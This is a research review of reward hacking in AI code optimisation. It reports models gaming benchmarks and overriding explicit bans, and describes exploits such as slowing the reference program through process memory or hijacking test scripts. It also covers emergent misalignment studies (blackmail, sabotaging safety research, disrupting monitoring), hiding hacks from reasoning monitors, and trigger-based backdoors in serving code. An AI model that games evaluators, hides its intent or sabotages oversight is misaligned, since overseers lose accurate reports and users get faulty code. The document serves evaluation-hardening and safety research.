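| Tuned to the visible configurations | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95x | 0.23x |
| Wrong on a path that the search never ran | 2 | Monte Carlo sampler, Opus 4.7 | 10.6x | Wrong answer |
| Method suited only to the visible data or sizes | 3 | Sorting cryptographic values into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87x | 1.02x |
| Hardware limit left no room for a gain | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26x | 1.00x |

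Nobody had asked the models to game the benchmark. In one task, every visible configuration set a parameter d to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case". The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original with d = 2, but only 0.90 times as fast with d = 3. The task description banned hard-coding such values as constants. The kernel did not break this rule, because it read d at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

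Some failures are hard to find by reading the code. One of Claude Opus 4.7's multiplication routines gave a 2.10x speedup on the visible configurations without checking for any particular setting. On the withheld configuration, the kernel used the routine 15 times per thread instead of 3, ran out of the chip's fastest storage and fell to 0.34x. The Monte Carlo sampler handled 8, 16 and 32 dimensions correctly, but with 24 the spread of its samples was wrong by about ten standard deviations, according to *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier paper on the scientific tasks.

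The bound explains why the visible scores offered so little protection. Each task had only about three visible configurations, so after ten yes-or-no answers the bound on the error exceeds the score's entire range. Gallego calculates that limiting the error to a tenth of the range would take about 530 independent configurations, or about 67,000 if the search also receives exact timings.

A withheld configuration is also useless if the model can guess it. Three task descriptions accidentally named the withheld configuration, and four winning kernels contained special code for it. All four passed, so the 30% failure rate does not include them. Gallego repeated the searches for these three tasks with and without the disclosure. The overall pass rate hardly changed, at seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. But on one cryptographic task, GPT-5.5's kernel reached 2.31x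 on the withheld configuration when the description named it and only 0.68x when it did not.

Even without a disclosure, models can guess values from public standards. Gallego therefore recommends choosing the withheld value from a range too large to list, and proves that writing special cases for individual values then gains very little. The proof does not cover methods that suit a whole range of sizes or a general pattern in the data. Two of the withheld sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed overfitted kernels because the models had prepared for powers of two.

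The 30% rate is uncertain because Gallego used one chip and ran one search for each combination of task and model. If the 53 results are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 44%. A language model assigned the causes, and a second one, without seeing the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 kernels. Gallego also repeated three of Claude Opus 4.7's searches. One gain did not recur. Another kernel again ran at about 0.89 times the original speed on the withheld configuration, but for a different reason.

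Running the hidden tests once, after the search, leaks nothing to the optimiser and takes little time, but engineers have to remember to do it. In AMD's kernel-optimisation software, the check on unseen input sizes is optional, and ordinary runs skip it (AMD, *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes*, 2026).

### Rare failures

A well-protected hidden test can put an upper bound on a program's average failure rate on inputs like those in the test. This helps catch kernels that skip work or handle only the benchmark's settings, provided the test covers other settings too. It is much less useful for catching rare failures. A kernel that is wrong for one random input in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, and an engineer would need about 3 million new inputs for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the search has already used 100 yes-or-no answers from the same test, the final kernel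 would have to pass about 72 million inputs to establish with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than one in a million. At that rate, a serving system that runs the kernel a billion times a day would still have about 1,000 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that real inputs follow the test distribution, but users can choose what they send. Suppose a kernel gives a wrong answer only when its input contains one particular 64-bit number in a fixed position. A random number matches it about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts, so the average failure rate is practically zero and no feasible random test will find the fault. But anyone who knows the number and can get it into the input can make the kernel fail every time.

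## Whether a weaker evaluator can hold against a stronger optimiser

Random tests will almost never find a fault that depends on one 64-bit number, but anyone who reads the code may notice the number. Engineers cannot read thousands of candidates, so they increasingly use language models to do it. These models can also search the evaluator for gaps before an optimiser finds them. They are often weaker than the optimiser, and a company that optimises code with its newest model has nothing more capable to check the results with.

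The evaluator's designers have some advantages that do not depend on capability. They can read the evaluator's source code and hide it from the optimiser. They can inspect candidates after the search ends, and rescore old ones when they learn of a new exploit. Fixing a test for one task can protect every other task that uses it. They can also reject anything doubtful, as long as some good candidates still pass.

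The optimiser needs only one gap that the designers failed to close. It also gets many attempts, so halving its chance of success on each one only roughly doubles the number it needs. The advantage of inspecting finished work applies only at the end, because the optimiser adapts to the scores it receives during the search.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested whether a weaker model can repair an evaluator well enough to withstand stronger models. To measure how many evaluators needed repair, they first told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests for 1,968 command-line tasks, taken from five agent benchmarks, without doing the tasks. The models could not see the tests, but at least one model succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Models may hack far fewer tasks when they are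 not told to.

Many tasks had several independent gaps. One asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display software, and by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected three. Closing one of these gaps leaves the others open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the attack after every repair. Each round has three roles, which language models normally fill:

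1. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task. It has up to three attempts, and sees summaries of those that failed.
2. If an attempt succeeds, a fixer edits the evaluator to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the solver passes.

The loop stops when all three of the hacker's attempts fail, or after ten rounds. Two additions give the weaker model information that a stronger attacker lacks. The hacker can read the evaluator's source code in the first eight rounds, and fixers working on different tasks share general repairs through a common repository.

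One attack on KernelBench shows the value of reading the source. The evaluator divides the reference program's running time by the candidate's, so slowing the reference also raises the score. The hacker searched the process's memory for the reference program and made it perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x. None of 49 attempts without access to the source found this trick.

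Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to both hack and fix the evaluator for KernelBench's 100 single operations. They then tested the repaired evaluator against two stronger models that could not read its source code. In some attacks, the model received one of 15 exploits that other teams had published, and in the rest it received no hints.

| Attacker | Attempts | Success before repair | Success after repair | 95% upper limit after repair |
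|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | 133 | 62% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 49 | 76% | 0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 49 | 61% | 0% | 6.1% |

The loop depended heavily on the two additions, shared repairs and access to the source. With neither, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded with 52% of the published exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without hints stayed at 61%. Sharing repairs alone reduced Gemini's rate with published exploits to 6%, and access to the source alone reduced it to 2%. The weaker model therefore held off the stronger ones mainly because it had more information and could reuse its work.

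### What zero successes can show

The upper limits in the table come from a simple calculation. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of 3/133, or 2.3%, for the published exploits and 3/49, or 6.1%, for each set of attacks without hints. These limits are high for an optimiser that makes thousands of attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be a 61% chance that all 49 attempts failed, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

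The attempts were not fully independent either, because the 133 attacks consist of about nine tries at each of 15 exploits. For judging whether the evaluator would block a new kind of exploit, the sample size is closer to 15, and the rule gives a limit of 20%. Even this limit assumes that future exploits resemble the published ones.

The attackers also received no feedback. Zhong and colleagues generated one set of attacks on square matrix multiplication and scored the same kernels against every version of the evaluator. They used a single task because all 100 tasks use the same test. Reusing the attacks is fair if the attacker never learns how the evaluator responds, but in an adaptive search the optimiser receives a score for every candidate. The loop's own hacker, which had feedback and usually the source code, had not run out of new exploits after 14 rounds, a count that includes rounds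 that only imported shared repairs.

An attack counted as successful only if the evaluator reported a speedup of at least 12x. The researchers chose this threshold to exclude a few arguably legitimate kernels that ran 10x to 12x faster by computing in TF32. A kernel that faked a 2x speedup would therefore count as a failed attack, although it could easily win a real search and its reported speed would often be within the hardware's limits.

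### A repair that blocked honest solutions

For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by using the fixed reference program as the solver. The task's instructions demonstrate load_inline, PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom GPU code, but the reference never calls it. One repair, meant to stop candidates from inspecting the evaluator, also disabled load_inline. The system kept the repair because the reference still passed. The final evaluator blocked every attack in the test set but also rejected every honest solution from both of the stronger models.

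In round 11, a fixer tested its work on a kernel that used load_inline, found the fault and narrowed the repair. But sharing had spread the mistake as efficiently as it spread good repairs, and later updates from the shared repository overwrote the correction.

The researchers eventually showed the fixer an honest kernel that the evaluator rejected and asked for the smallest change to the evaluator that would let the kernel pass. The corrected evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still blocked every attack. The success rates in the table are for this version.

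An earlier version of the evaluator shows why both rates matter. After round 5, it accepted none of Gemini's attacks without hints, but only because it rejected everything, including the honest solutions. With the same correction, it accepted 98% of the honest solutions and 61% of the attacks.

Overly strict repairs can also distort comparisons between models. The version from round 11 accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's. It ran every trial in a new thread, which broke kernels that managed their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, as Claude's often did.

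### Why Terminal Bench was harder

The loop achieved much less on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers many kinds of command-line work. The success rate of published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and with three attempts per task it could still hack 30% of the tasks, down from 56%. The repaired evaluators accepted 65% of honest solutions, down from 76%.

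KernelBench differs from Terminal Bench mainly in that all its tasks share one narrow evaluator, so a repair to the timer on one task protects all of them. The final evaluator for the matrix-multiplication task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench's tasks share some of the code that launches the tests, but each task has its own definition of success, and repairing one definition rarely helps other tasks.

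Terminal Bench also has a weaker trust boundary, because its tests run in an environment that the agent can change. All eight published exploits take advantage of this. Some replace the command shell or the Python interpreter. Another leaves a program running in the background that overwrites the test script as soon as it appears. This worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% after them. Better tests offer little protection on a machine that the agent controls. In one task, the agent has to destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but within the test container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no repair to the test script can detect the difference.

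Optimising a single kernel is much closer to KernelBench, since the kernel has a fixed interface and many tasks can share one evaluator. An agent that edits a whole serving system from a command line is more like the agents in Terminal Bench, and in that case the weaker results are probably the better guide.

### KernelGuard

KernelGuard provides evidence from live use. Baslak and colleagues built it for KernelBot, an open platform that hosts competitions in writing fast GPU code. The evaluation code is public, which removes one of the designers' advantages, because entrants can study it as closely as the organisers can. *KernelBot* reports that the platform publishes all submissions at the end of each competition, so entrants can also learn from earlier exploits.

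KernelGuard combines expert-written rules, a conservative physical limit on running time, and an LLM judge that can use tools to investigate a submission. When the judge is highly confident that it has found a hack, the finding can become a new rule. A rule takes far less compute to run than a language model, and a person can read it to see why it rejected a kernel.

Baslak and colleagues measured the rate of hacked submissions in three competitions for AMD chips over 32 days. It was 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before the organisers introduced KernelGuard and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards.

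A fall this large would be very unlikely by chance if each submission were independent. But an agent can submit variants of one exploit hundreds of times, so a few entrants could account for much of the change. Entrants may also behave differently as a competition goes on. How much of the fall KernelGuard caused is hard to judge without a similar competition that ran over the same period but didn't use it.

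The count also includes only detected hacks. At the earlier rate, the later submissions would have contained about 1,410 hacks, but the count is 152. Entrants may have written fewer hacks because they expected to get caught, or they may have switched to exploits that nobody noticed. The measured rate would fall the same way in either case.

Organisers could separate these explanations by closely examining a random sample of the submissions that passed. If 300 were all clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the rate of undetected hacks, at 95% confidence. A bound of 0.37% would require about 810 clean submissions. Organisers could also apply the final set of rules to submissions from both periods, so that improvements to the detector would not affect the comparison.

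Other teams repair their evaluators as they discover exploits. Qu and colleagues list several in their survey of kernel-writing systems. CUDA-L1's developers corrected the timing after finding hacks during training, and the developers of a system called Recursive keep revising a hack detector and add manual and AI review.

### Language models as judges

*EvilGenie* compares LLM judges with held-out tests on the same programs. The researchers gave coding agents contest problems with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held out up to ten tests per problem. The judges read the problem and the final program.

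The held-out tests detected hacking poorly. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks and three used shortcuts that could not solve the whole problem, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more programs with such shortcuts passed every visible and held-out test.

GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with clear specifications, it found every hack and raised one false alarm. Across all 308 programs in the comparison, including those for problems with faulty tests, it missed 2 of 12 hacks (17%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. Most of these errors were in debatable cases. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed half of the hacks.

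Twelve hacks are too few to establish that a judge is reliable. Even a judge that found all 12 could have a true miss rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Human reviewers also looked mainly at programs that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would probably be counted as honest.

The comparison also used short programs. In earlier work that *EvilGenie* cites, judges performed much worse on real software projects than on contest problems, and optimised kernels can be thousands of lines long. A candidate can also include comments meant to influence the judge, which would have no effect on a held-out test.

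A judge that works well for measuring how often models cheat may be too lenient for choosing a winner. In the earlier selection example, the evaluator accepted 100 real improvements and 10 false ones, and the false ones ranked highest. If its errors were independent, a judge that misses 17% of hacks would let at least one of the ten through 84% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a judge that misses only about 0.5% of hacks.

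False alarms matter much less in this setting. A METR study cited in *EvilGenie* had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, which would remove about five of the 100 real improvements. An engineer choosing a winner can therefore tell the judge to reject anything suspicious, as long as the judge does not reject the best honest methods every time.

### The Verification Horizon

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so developers must keep improving the evaluator alongside the model. The argument starts from the premise that an evaluator should be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand a model that tries to exploit it. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only part of what users want. LLM judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts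 are too slow and expensive for training.

In its main experiment on hacking, the Qwen Team trained a model to fix bugs in real software projects. Tests determined whether each fix worked, and a monitor checked the model's commands, file edits and internet use for signs of cheating, such as looking up the original fix. The model received a penalty when its behaviour matched a known pattern of cheating. A reviewing agent regularly inspected new runs and added any new tricks to the list of known patterns.

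On average across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model solved while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated more.

The monitor that shaped the training also counted the hacks in these results. If the model had learned a trick that was not on the list, solutions that used it would have counted as clean. The experiment therefore shows that the model largely stopped the cheating the monitor could detect, but an independent review would be needed to determine how much other cheating remained.

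The unmonitored run does support the claim about fixed evaluators. Its pass rate could keep rising while the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, so the same tests became a worse measure of clean solutions as the model learned from them. Another result suggests that removing leaks helps but leaves some ways to cheat. After the team removed several known leaks, runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, compared with 60% overall, but runs in which it retrieved the original solution passed 72% of the time.

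The judges also had problems. When judges graded web pages from source code and screenshots, a model could raise its score by writing longer code. This did not work on a judge that operated the page in a browser. The Qwen Team used an agent to judge whole software projects, but it often read the code without running it and sometimes repaired a program before grading it. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 67% of the time, up from 58%, but even longer instructions lowered this to 60%.

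The general claim is broader than this evidence supports. The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. But an evaluator does not have to decide every case, since it can reject any program that comes without a proof. What users want is also much easier to specify for a kernel than for a web page. The claim is therefore more convincing for tests and judges than for every possible evaluator.

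When engineers improve the evaluator alongside the model, they always fix an exploit some time after it is first used. In a search, they can make up for this delay by rescoring the stored candidates, but a model in training has already learned from the false rewards.

### Do stronger models hack more often?

This delay would matter less if more capable models hacked less often, but the evidence conflicts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

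Several sources suggest that more capable models hack more often. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions or one another, so a model can pass only by cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. According to Rogero, Claude models were an exception. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found a similar trend on other coding benchmarks, except among GPT models. In METR's tests of longer software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model can do.

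Other results point the opposite way. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores for stronger models. *EvilGenie* found no clear trend in hacking over time across all developers, but hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. Srikanth and colleagues also measured less hacking in later versions of their self-improving agent, but only the agent's code changed while the model stayed the same. This result is evidence that better agent software can reduce hacking, but it does not show what a stronger model would do.

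Part of the conflict may come from how often models fail to solve tasks honestly. Suppose a weak model solves 60% of tasks honestly and hacks half of the rest, for a hacking rate of 20%. A stronger model solves 95% honestly and hacks four-fifths of the rest, for a rate of 4%. The stronger model hacks less often overall but is more likely to hack when it cannot solve a task honestly. Its hacking rate would rise on harder tasks. In a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, some models did not hack on standard tasks but did on harder versions.

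ImpossibleBench avoids the problem by making its tasks impossible to pass honestly, but its results also depend on the task. *EvilGenie* compares those results with results on its own nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests. GPT-5 hacked almost none of ImpossibleBench's contest problems in one setup, but four of the nine in *EvilGenie*. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were about 5% on ImpossibleBench's problems and 33% on the nine. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is arguably valid than one that is plainly wrong. The choice of tasks can matter even more. METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks and 0.7% on another.

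Code optimisation may encourage reward hacking even in models that rarely cheat on ordinary programming tasks. A model fixing a bug can't improve its score once all the tests pass, but a model writing a kernel can almost always score higher by making the kernel appear faster. The incentive to cheat therefore does not disappear as models improve, and it may grow as kernels approach the hardware's limits and real speedups become harder to find.

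The evidence is more consistent on how models hack. Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In a search with 10,000 candidates, reducing the share that attempt a hack from 10% to 1% would still leave 100 attempts, and one successful attempt to reveal the hidden tests could expose them for the rest of the search.

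## From gaming a score to deliberate sabotage

When GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to expose the tests, it attacked the evaluator, but only to get a higher score. Sabotage requires a harmful aim. An engineer usually cannot observe a model's aim, but she can check whether the bad behaviour raises the score. Skipping work does, because it makes a kernel faster. Hidden code that copies users' data makes the kernel slightly slower, so selecting for speed does not favour it.

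The pessimistic argument about selection therefore extends to sabotage only if we also assume a source of harmful code, either a model that acquired a harmful aim in training or a person who tampered with the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking begins, similarly argues that hacking can emerge in otherwise well-behaved models from an imperfect score and enough optimisation, while other forms of misalignment require some strategic deception.

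Gaming can still do serious harm. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. But sabotage matters more for catastrophic risk, because a saboteur can choose when to do damage, while a gamed kernel usually does damage in proportion to how often its shortcut gives a wrong answer.

### Hacking against instructions

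In June 2025, METR published a test of whether a better prompt would stop reward hacking. OpenAI's o3 had to make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster while still producing almost the same weights. o3 could cheat by copying finished weights instead of training the model. METR tried the original prompt and four additions to it.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
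|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will speed up research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Misunderstanding of the task can hardly explain a 70% cheating rate after an explicit ban, though it might explain cheating under the original prompt. The differences between the prompts may be chance. The result isn't evidence of hostility, since the shortcut raised the score in every case.

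o3 is now an old model, but later ones behave similarly on some tasks. Rogero collects several results from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on real software bugs, and the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The research organisation Transluce studied real coding sessions, where no benchmark score was at stake. It found many cases of models overstating their success or weakening monitoring and review, and classed nearly 2% as severe.

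These rates come from different tasks, so they do not form a trend, but they suggest that telling a model not to cheat is weak protection when the score rewards cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, the models wrote out a rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, and often framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model can therefore plan an exploit without aiming to do harm.

### What training on a flawed score teaches

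Training on a flawed score can turn an occasional shortcut into a habit. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that write Triton, a language for GPU kernels. Their strict verifier combines automatic rules with an LLM judge and rejects programs that leave the main computation to PyTorch. The table gives the share of KernelBench tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, without and with this verifier.

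| Model | Single operations, without | Single operations, with | Short sequences, without | Short sequences, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton's developers had trained it with a simpler check. It appeared to solve nearly all the short sequences but actually solved 1% of them. AutoTriton and another specialised model also wrote programs with this fault more often than the general models they came from, so their training probably reinforced the shortcut.

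Woo and colleagues trained TritonRL against the strict verifier and conclude that the model writes genuine kernels. The results support this for single operations, but on short sequences of operations its success rate still fell from 77% to 23% when the verifier was applied. Most of the rejected shortcuts would do little harm in use, because they leave the work to PyTorch, which computes the right answer at its usual speed.

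Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, consider LLM judges too imprecise and check programs by running them. One hack they describe skipped the real computation when the program was in training mode, the default during evaluation. Their check runs each program in and out of training mode, records which Triton kernels start, and rejects the program if none do. Training stalled after about 50 steps without this check. Adding it reduced the share of hacks on short sequences from about 20% to 3%, although these figures presumably count only hacks the check can detect.

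Kernels that did almost nothing also passed the check. One replaced a sum that took 0.014% of the GPU's running time and left the rest to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of running time spent in its own kernels and filtered out most low-impact examples. These changes made speedups of at least 1.2x much more common.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes a third approach. An automatic check starts at the program's entry point, follows every name it finds, and gives a score of zero if it never reaches a kernel. It can pass a program that never runs its kernel or throws away the kernel's output, because the kernel's name still appears in the code. GPT-5 therefore reads the programs that pass to look for such cases. Training raised the share of correct kernels at the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The evaluation tool also tells the model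 why it classed a program as a hack and how to avoid the problem. This helps a model that made an honest mistake, but it also reveals how the detector works.

Models that learn some exploits can become more likely to use others they haven't practised. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used the others more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Qwen models did so only when asked. Blocking a known exploit after a model has learned it may therefore leave the model still inclined to use others.

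In another experiment that Rogero cites, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what its users, its developer and the grading algorithm wanted, then tested whose preferences it followed when these conflicted. As o3's training progressed, it increasingly favoured the grader's.

Flawed tests can also reward code that weakens security. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 bug fixes from the data behind an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the known correct code. When Rajan ran the fixes, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct one on a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. One of the wrong fixes checked for the tests' random-number seeds and returned stored answers. Another removed two security checks, including the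 requirement for an encrypted connection, from the part of a program that issues access tokens.

The second fix makes a service easier to attack, but nobody had to intend harm. Its author, also a model, only had to pass tests that didn't cover those checks. The 6.9% figure is uncertain because language models made all the judgements. Based on a second model's review, the plausible range is 6.4% to 10.5%. Rajan does not claim that such examples make a model worse, and cites a controlled experiment in which training on leaky tests changed held-out results by only 0.20 points.

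### Whether hacking spreads to sabotage

The main evidence that learned hacking can lead to sabotage comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers gave a model synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and then it also deceived people, cooperated with malicious users, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research, although the training had not rewarded any of this. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

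Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable for this task. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer conflicts with its instructions, and the broader misbehaviour mostly does not appear. Anthropic recommends the method as one defence among several.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the available hacks in the prompt. Successful training runs ended with a hacking rate of almost 100%. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Eight came from automated audits. In the other two, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or fabricate a legal violation by a colleague to increase its own influence.

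The models that learned to hack became more misaligned, with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across training runs. Models with the inoculation prompt also hacked, but their scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance, without changing the later training prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended this view in debate. Yet after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. A developer therefore can't rely on what a model says about hacking to predict how hacking will change it.

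Other replications found less misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models that learned to hack consistently, but measured low rates of misalignment on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that encouraged hacking, contrary to Anthropic's result, but the researchers acknowledge that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports that training with reinforcement learning alone produced hacking without egregious misalignment. Hacking can spread to sabotage, but whether it does seems to depend heavily on the model and on how it learned to hack.

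Inoculation may also hide some misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on flawed examples with an inoculation prompt. The models passed standard tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger the misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite.

Diluting the bad examples had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples, and the problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. The effect may therefore be weaker in reinforcement learning,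 but it is still a concern for code optimisation. Almost every prompt there resembles the coding training, so a chat-based safety test could miss misalignment that appears when the optimiser is working on code.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Hidden harmful code doesn't raise the score, so the score is a poor way to detect it. The model's written reasoning may be more informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that models often described their hacks openly during training. One considered making a verification function always return true, and another decided to skip the work for empty inputs and ended its plan with "Let's hack". A second model can read this reasoning and flag the run.

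The obvious next step is to penalise flagged runs in training. Baker and colleagues found that this can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to hack. Suppose a task is too hard to solve honestly, a successful hack earns 1 point, and the penalty for suspicious reasoning is 2 points:

| Behaviour | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0 |
| Hack with open reasoning | −1 |
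| Hack with innocent-looking reasoning | 1 |

Training favours the third behaviour because the penalty applies to describing the hack, not to the hack itself. Penalising the hack would give a better incentive if the evaluator could always detect it, but then the evaluator would hardly need to read the reasoning.

Developers can avoid this by using the monitor only to find problems and keeping its verdicts out of the training reward. A search has a milder version of the same problem, even without retraining. If the search discards every candidate with suspicious reasoning, the remaining hacks are the ones the monitor missed. If the search also reports each rejection to the model, the model can adapt its next attempt.

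### What serving code can reach

A serving system has to keep the model's weights in memory, receive users' requests in readable form and return the model's answers. It usually also writes the logs that engineers use to find out what happened. Code that runs with the system's full permissions may be able to reach all of these.

If a hostile patch leaked a leading model's weights, anyone with a copy could run the model without its developer's safeguards. A patch that changed the model's answers could affect every product that depends on it, as well as the code it writes and its judgements of other models' code. Altered logs could hide either kind of damage. If a company uses a model to optimise the system that serves it, a hostile patch could also weaken the controls on that model.

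A kernel may have this kind of access because many submissions include ordinary code that prepares the data and starts the GPU program, and this code often runs inside the larger process. Zhong and colleagues' attacking model used such access to search the evaluator's memory. In a serving process, the same access would put users' data within reach.

### Faults that wait for a trigger

Suppose a patch has handled 10 billion ordinary requests without a fault. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such requests is below 3 in 10 billion, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence against an accidental bug, because such a bug does not depend on who sends the request or whether anyone is testing.

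The evidence is much weaker against code that misbehaves only on a chosen trigger, like the kernel that fails on one particular 64-bit number. The bound still holds for ordinary requests, but anyone who knows the trigger can choose when the next failure happens. Even a trial on live traffic won't expose the fault if nobody uses the trigger during that time.

Models can already write code that behaves differently under test. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, one patch changed its behaviour only when particular test functions were running. The kernel that skipped its work in training mode did something similar. Both exploited a test to get a better result, so they are evidence of ability, not of a harmful aim. The fine-tuned models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments are loosely analogous, since they looked safe until a prompt contained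 the right cue.

Reading the source code helps, but it cannot protect anyone from untrusted tools that process the code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, reached this conclusion in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He explained how a compiler could secretly add a back door to a login program and pass the same alteration on to later versions of itself, while the source code of both programs looked clean.

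The lecture is relevant to optimisers that work below the level of source code. AlphaEvolve, for example, edited the compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, which few engineers would normally read. An optimiser that changes compilers or evaluators could also affect every later program that passes through them.

### How much harm a patch can do

Sceptics can reasonably reply that most kernels offer little opportunity for sabotage. A kernel that multiplies two matrices of fixed size, with no access to files or the network, can return wrong numbers but can't send data anywhere by itself. It also receives intermediate values instead of the user's text, which makes it harder to target a particular person or topic. And if engineers find that its output is wrong, they can restore the old version.

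This argument depends on the kind of patch:

| Patch | What it could affect | What a rollback cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for tile sizes or job placement | Speed and capacity | Lost time |
| A GPU kernel confined to its own inputs and output | Its own results | Wrong answers already in use |
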